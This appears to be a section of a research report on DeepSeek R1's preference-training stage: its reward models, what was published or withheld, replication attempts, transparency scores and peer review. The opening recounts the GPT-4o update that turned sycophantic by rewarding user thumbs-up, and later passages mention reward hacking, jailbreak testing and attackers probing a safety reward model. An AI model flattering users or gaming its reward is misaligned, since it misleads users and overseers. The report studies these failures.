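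OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the test and trial results. The user trial was a weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had also used as a reward. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the trial too.

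OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, which a user reproduced on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

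The GPT-4o update is good evidence that a preference signal can mislead training even when it comes directly from real users. It also shows that the kind of human feedback matters, so adding more might not improve on the AI judge that produced R1's helpfulness labels. A paid annotator with written criteria and time to check facts may notice an error that a user misses when quickly clicking to show whether they liked an answer. OpenAI has not published a version of the update without the button data, so its account of the cause is an informed judgement, not an experimental result. GPT-4o is also not a reasoning model.

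OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and allowing behaviour problems to block a release even when user trials go well. Such tests need regular replacement. By June 2026, *Narration-of-Thought* found that an established set of sycophancy questions could no longer distinguish between the four current models it examined.

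## Attempts to reproduce the method and audits of disclosure

Nobody outside DeepSeek can rerun R1's preference training exactly. The paper and its supplement describe the method in some detail, but DeepSeek withheld most of the materials needed to repeat it. Guo and colleagues report that the company released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models that imitate R1, along with code for running them and a sample of data. Their list does not include the reward models, the datasets that trained them, or the intermediate versions of R1. An outsider can still attempt an approximate copy, but some parts would be much closer to the original than others.

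### What DeepSeek published and what is missing

| Item | Status | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Judging prompt for helpfulness | Published | The full text, and the rule of four judgements in random order |
| Dataset sizes | Published | 66,000 pairs for helpfulness and 106,000 labelled answers for safety |
| Main settings for the reward models | Published | One epoch, batch size 256, learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
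| Length of preference training | Published | The last 400 of 1,700 steps |
| Filter for clear preferences | Partly published | A threshold of 1, without the scale |
| Sources of the requests | Partly published | "Public datasets" and consenting users, without names or proportions |
| Starting checkpoint of the reward models | Partly published | The architecture, but not which weights training began from |
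| Settings for the last stage | Partly published | A temperature of 0.7, with "most" other settings carried over |
| Preference pairs | Unpublished | Nothing beyond their number and how DeepSeek made them |
| Safety labels and guidelines | Unpublished | The names of the two labels |
| Reward-model weights | Unpublished | Nothing |
| R1 Dev3, from which the last stage began | Unpublished | Benchmark scores only |
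| Share of general prompts in the last 400 steps | Unpublished | Nothing |

The helpfulness model is easier to rebuild than it appears from the table. DeepSeek-V3 labeled its preference pairs, and anyone can download that model, so an outsider can give it the same prompt and label a new set of pairs. This would not be possible if people had supplied the labels.

An outsider reproducing the method would still have to guess which model wrote the candidate answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes generating the preference pairs by prompting V3, which could mean that V3 wrote the answers, judged them, or both. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model scores a policy's answers more accurately when it has trained on that policy's own answers. A reward model trained on V3's answers might therefore be less effective for training R1 Dev3 than one trained on Dev3's answers.

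Anyone reproducing the reward model also has to guess its starting checkpoint. V3 and R1 have the same architecture, so a reward model with that architecture could have started from the base model, from V3, or from an intermediate version of R1. V3 is the most likely candidate because its own reward model started from a fine-tuned version of V3. With only 66,000 training pairs, a model that could already follow instructions would probably have had a large advantage over the base model.

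The safety model is much harder to copy. An outsider would need to know what DeepSeek's guidelines counted as unsafe, who or what applied them, and how many of the 106,000 answers were labelled safe and how many unsafe. The supplement prints the standards that the chat service's filter uses, which could serve as a substitute, but DeepSeek does not say that it labelled the training data by the same standards. A single rule about song lyrics might noticeably change the model's score on HarmBench, so even small differences between the standards could matter.

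DeepSeek did not publish the share of general prompts in each batch, which affects how strong the preference training was. It had about 88,000 reasoning problems, if the 8,000 bug-fixing problems are counted, and 78,000 general prompts. If it sampled from them in proportion, general prompts made up 47% of each batch. If it also used 32 questions per step, as in the earlier stage, the policy would have trained on about 6,000 general prompts in 400 steps, about 925 of them on safety. At a share of 10%, those numbers would fall to 1,280 and about 200. Someone who followed every published setting could give the policy several times more or less safety training than R1 received.

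### Ambiguities in the paper

Some of the published details also conflict with one another. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the helpfulness reward as a function of two answers:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{helpful}} = RM_{\text{helpful}}(\text{Response}_A,\text{Response}_B)$$

The reward model's head outputs a single score, and GRPO needs one number for each answer. The simplest explanation is that the formula describes training, in which the loss compares the scores of two answers, and that the model later scored each answer alone. The formula could also mean that the model read two answers together and judged which was better. Anyone reproducing the method on that reading would need far more computation to score each group of answers, and would have to convert the comparisons into rewards.

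In one case the two readings lead to the same training. Suppose the verdict on a pair is just the difference between two underlying scores, and each answer's reward is its average margin over the rest of the group:

$$\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i-r_j)=\frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i-\text{mean}(r)\big)$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor *G*/(*G* − 1), so every advantage is the same as with separate scores. The two readings give different advantages if the reward model's rating of an answer depends on which answer it is compared with. For example, the model might rate a plain condolence letter as warm beside a curt one and cold beside an effusive one, which a single score per answer cannot represent.

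In DeepSeek's chart of reward hacking, the reward rises along an axis from 3 to 5. It therefore can't be a margin within a group, since those margins always average zero, or a probability of winning, which would stay between 0 and 1. The chart fits either separate scores or comparisons with a fixed reference answer, but *DeepSeek-R1* mentions no reference answer for helpfulness, so separate scoring is the better guess.

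The descriptions of the safety data also conflict. According to the description of the reward models, DeepSeek labelled answers "safe" or "unsafe" and trained on them pointwise, in explicit contrast to the pairwise helpfulness model. But according to the description of the data, both reward models learned from "ranked responses".

Training on rankings would produce a different kind of model. It could learn that a refusal with a helpline number is better than a bare refusal, but its scores would have no fixed point separating safe from unsafe answers. The explicit contrast makes pointwise training more likely, and "ranked" may loosely describe a dataset in which safe answers rank above unsafe ones.

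Even with pointwise labels, someone reproducing the method must decide whether the reward is the classifier's raw output, which can be any number, or the probability that a sigmoid turns it into. Suppose three safe answers have raw outputs of 8, 6 and 5. Used directly, these give GRPO advantages of 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07. The corresponding probabilities of 0.9997, 0.9975 and 0.9933 give advantages of 1.07, 0.26 and −1.33. Training would make the middle answer less likely with raw outputs but more likely with probabilities, although the classifier is almost certain that all three answers are safe.

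The missing scale for the helpfulness filter could also change the data. In the earlier wedding example, "slightly better" counted as 1 point for the pair, and four such verdicts were not enough to keep it. If the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1, the difference is 2 and the pair passes. The stricter scoring leaves fewer, clearer pairs, while the looser scoring keeps many close pairs, which have noisier labels but are more like the answers the reward model later has to distinguish during GRPO.

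An outsider could normally work out the scale by trying several and seeing which one removes the right share of pairs. That share is unknown here because DeepSeek reports only the 66,000 pairs that remained, not the number it started with.

There is a smaller discrepancy in the count of general prompts. A table in the supplement lists 66,000 for helpfulness and harmlessness together, while the text gives 66,000 for helpfulness and another 12,000 for harmlessness. The table also leaves the 8,000 bug-fixing problems out of its total for code, so it probably lists only the main part of each dataset. The number of helpfulness prompts equals the number of preference pairs, which suggests that DeepSeek may have used the same requests to train the reward model and the policy. If so, the reward model had already been trained on two answers to each request, and its scores may have been more reliable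 while the policy was being trained than they would be on new requests.

### What the replications rebuilt

Most early attempts to reproduce R1 concentrated on reasoning. The best-known, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), set out three steps: reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and show that several stages of training can turn a base model into a finished one.

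Hugging Face announced in May 2025 that it had completed the first step. It had collected 350,000 verified reasoning traces from R1 in mathematics, coding and science, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. The table compares the result with DeepSeek's own model of that size.

| Test | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
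| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

This is a good reproduction, but DeepSeek's small models never had preference training, so matching them doesn't test R1's last stage. The project's code supports supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and the rewards its guide describes are code tests and a format check. An outsider could extend the GRPO script to use a preference reward, but the three-step plan does not mention one.

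Hugging Face also retested DeepSeek's six small models and came within about one to three standard deviations of the published results. The largest gap on AIME was for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 63.0 compared with DeepSeek's reported 70.0. Part of the difference may come from the number of answers averaged per question, which DeepSeek gave only as a range from 4 to 64. The retests covered only mathematics, science and programming, so they did not test the large gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which are the main evidence for R1's preference training.

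*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a wider survey, found the same concentration. It organises its account of the replications around supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for accuracy, format and length. It discusses reward modelling and preference optimisation separately, as further directions for reasoning models.

Reproductions of the checkable-reward stage did well. DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's method to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Starting from the same base model, Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1%, and DAPO and VAPO, which changed the training algorithm, reached 50.0% and 60.4%. Reproductions can also show which parts of a method are unnecessary. Open-Reasoner-Zero found that with a well-designed prompt, a model rewarded only for correct answers quickly learned the required format, so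 a separate format reward may not be needed. An equivalent test of R1's preference stage would involve removing the safety model or the length balancing and measuring what changed.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues discuss requests such as writing and role-play mainly as data to imitate. They compare eight datasets besides DeepSeek's own, and only AM, which has 1.4 million examples, includes material unrelated to reasoning. A model that imitates R1's answers to general requests may pick up some of R1's preferences, but this copies the result of preference training without testing how DeepSeek produced it.

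Timing explains much of the gap, because the survey and Hugging Face's announcement both date from May 2025, four months before DeepSeek published the details of its preference training. The two sources show what the first replications focused on, but they don't rule out a later attempt to reproduce the preference stage.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle to reproducing the method than the cost of computing time, because a faithful copy needs a 671-billion-parameter policy and reward models of the same size. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800 chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours. R1-Zero, the supervised data and R1 together took about 147,000 chip-hours, which Scientific American puts at $294,000. At the implied rate of $2 an hour, R1 alone cost about $82,000, and the 400 steps with preference rewards accounted for only part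 of that.

Reproducing the method with a smaller model would cost less but be less conclusive. Guo and colleagues report that early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME results, and that large gains appeared only at 32 billion parameters and above. Others later succeeded with 7-billion-parameter models, including some that started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. If an attempt to reproduce the preference stage on a small model failed, the cause could therefore be the base model rather than a fault in DeepSeek's method.

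### Projects with open preference data

Some developers have released the parts that DeepSeek withheld. The Allen Institute for AI published the preference data and training code for Tulu 3 and for OLMo 3, a later family that includes reasoning models. Outsiders can rerun the preference stage of either project, change the data and measure the effect. But both projects used direct preference optimisation for that stage, so rerunning it reveals little about how a policy behaves during long training against a separate reward model.

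Reward models with public weights fill part of that gap. NVIDIA, which makes the Nemotron models, published its HelpSteer3-Preference comparisons and reward models trained on them, and Skywork published the weights of its scalar reward models. Several training experiments described earlier depended on such releases. Yin et al. and Weng et al. both used Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, and Liu and Wang exposed the weakness of Rubric-ARM, another public model, by training a policy against it.

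The same experiments on R1's reward models would answer questions that DeepSeek's paper leaves open. Outsiders could test whether the helpfulness model favours long answers within a single type of request if they had its weights. They could also have people judge a sample of the 66,000 pairs, if one were available, and measure how often V3 made the same choice. If they had R1 Dev3, they could run the last stage with and without the preference rewards to measure how much of the AlpacaEval gain came from the reward models.

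Researchers could approximate R1's last stage today with an open reasoning model, checkable problems, and a public reward model for general prompts. This would test the general design of a brief preference stage after long reasoning training, but not DeepSeek's particular reward models. If the result differed from R1's, nobody could tell which of the many substitutions was responsible.

### Transparency scores

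*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. DeepSeek was in a middle group of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that averaged 36.

Releasing a model's weights was a poor indicator of how open a company is about training. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged a score of 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

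DeepSeek did not prepare a report for the index, so the researchers compiled its entry from public documents. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, partly because they could disclose new facts. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of effort as well as secrecy. The average was 58 the year before, but the index has since changed many of its questions, so the two years' averages are not directly comparable.

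In Stanford CRFM's report on DeepSeek, the individual marks are more informative about the reward models than the total is. DeepSeek earned 5 of the 20 points for data. Two of them were for naming the sources and purpose of its synthetic data, which the *Nature* paper had made clearer. It earned no points for disclosing the sources of new human-written data, the instructions it gave annotators, or their pay and working conditions. It also earned none on whether an independent party could access its data, or whether the data was described well enough for someone to replicate it.

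DeepSeek earned the points for disclosing its training stages and their objectives. The evidence quoted for the stages is a passage from the January preprint that describes R1's last stage as "taking into account prompts from all scenarios" and does not mention a reward model. A company can earn full points for its stages without explaining how its preference training works, and none of the index's 100 questions is specifically about reward models. The index is a fair measure of general openness, but a developer could raise its score a lot without making its preference training easier to reproduce.

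### The debate over the *Nature* paper

Peer review produced most of what outsiders know about R1's reward models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, called its publication "a very welcome precedent". Huan Sun of Ohio State University, quoted by Scientific American, said that rigorous review helps to verify a model's validity and usefulness, and that other firms should submit their models to it. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* described it as rare for an AI company to let outside scientists examine its models for publication.

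The review also addressed press reports that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had read web pages that contained AI-generated text. Tunstall could not be completely sure, but thought that replications by other laboratories showed the recipe to be good enough without OpenAI's outputs. His argument applies only to the reasoning training, which others had reproduced. For the preference stage, readers have to rely on DeepSeek's description.

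A commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* argues that the review did not go far enough, and its author explains why in a post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*. The critic writes that the supplement gives counts for the mathematics problems and the code, but does not say where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them, or whether they raise problems of bias or copyright. The critic compares this to a chemistry paper that does not name its reagents.

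The comparison fits the preference data. DeepSeek describes the procedure well, but "publicly available datasets" could mean anything from homework questions to role-play, and a reward model trained on one would score answers to the other inaccurately. The critic proposes a standard template for documenting data, based on the existing Datasheets for Datasets scheme. For R1's reward models, it could record which public datasets the requests came from, which models wrote the answers, and who applied the safety labels. DeepSeek could publish this information without releasing any user's requests.

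The critic's complaint about safety is less convincing as stated. The critic calls DeepSeek's safety evaluation thorough but "static", and says it cannot detect what malicious users will try. DeepSeek tested attempts to bypass R1's safeguards and published the poor results. A narrower version of the objection still holds, because attackers can adapt to a model's responses and a prepared set of prompts cannot. The critic also says that the paper never discusses who is responsible when R1 produces harmful content, which is a question of governance that more detail about the reward models would not answer.

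### Reasons for withholding data

The supplement's section on open weights, code and data lists what DeepSeek released but doesn't explain why it left out the rest. Privacy is a plausible reason, because some of the helpfulness requests came from users who had agreed to share their data to improve the model, but not necessarily to have it published. These requests may contain personal details, such as the name, employer and grievance in a request for help with a resignation letter.

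But privacy can explain only part of what is missing, because it does not apply to requests from datasets that are already public, or to V3's verdicts on them. Contracts could also prevent publication, since DeepSeek says in its general policy that it licenses some data from other companies. However, *DeepSeek-R1* does not list licensed data among the sources of its preference requests.

Competition could be another reason, because a rival could use the reward models to train its own policy towards the same preferences. This reason is weaker for DeepSeek than for a company that keeps its models private, because rivals can already download R1 and imitate its answers. Safety is a better reason to withhold some of the material. The 106,000 labelled answers include unsafe ones, and an attacker with the safety model's weights could search for harmful text that the model scores as safe.

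Limited access to the data would avoid some of these problems. A company earns the transparency index's point for data access if it names one independent organisation that can inspect the data, and it may still earn the point if it justifies withholding narrow parts. An auditor could then compare a sample of V3's choices with human judgements, or check the safety labels against the guidelines, and publish only the results. Stanford CRFM found no information that DeepSeek had given anyone such access.
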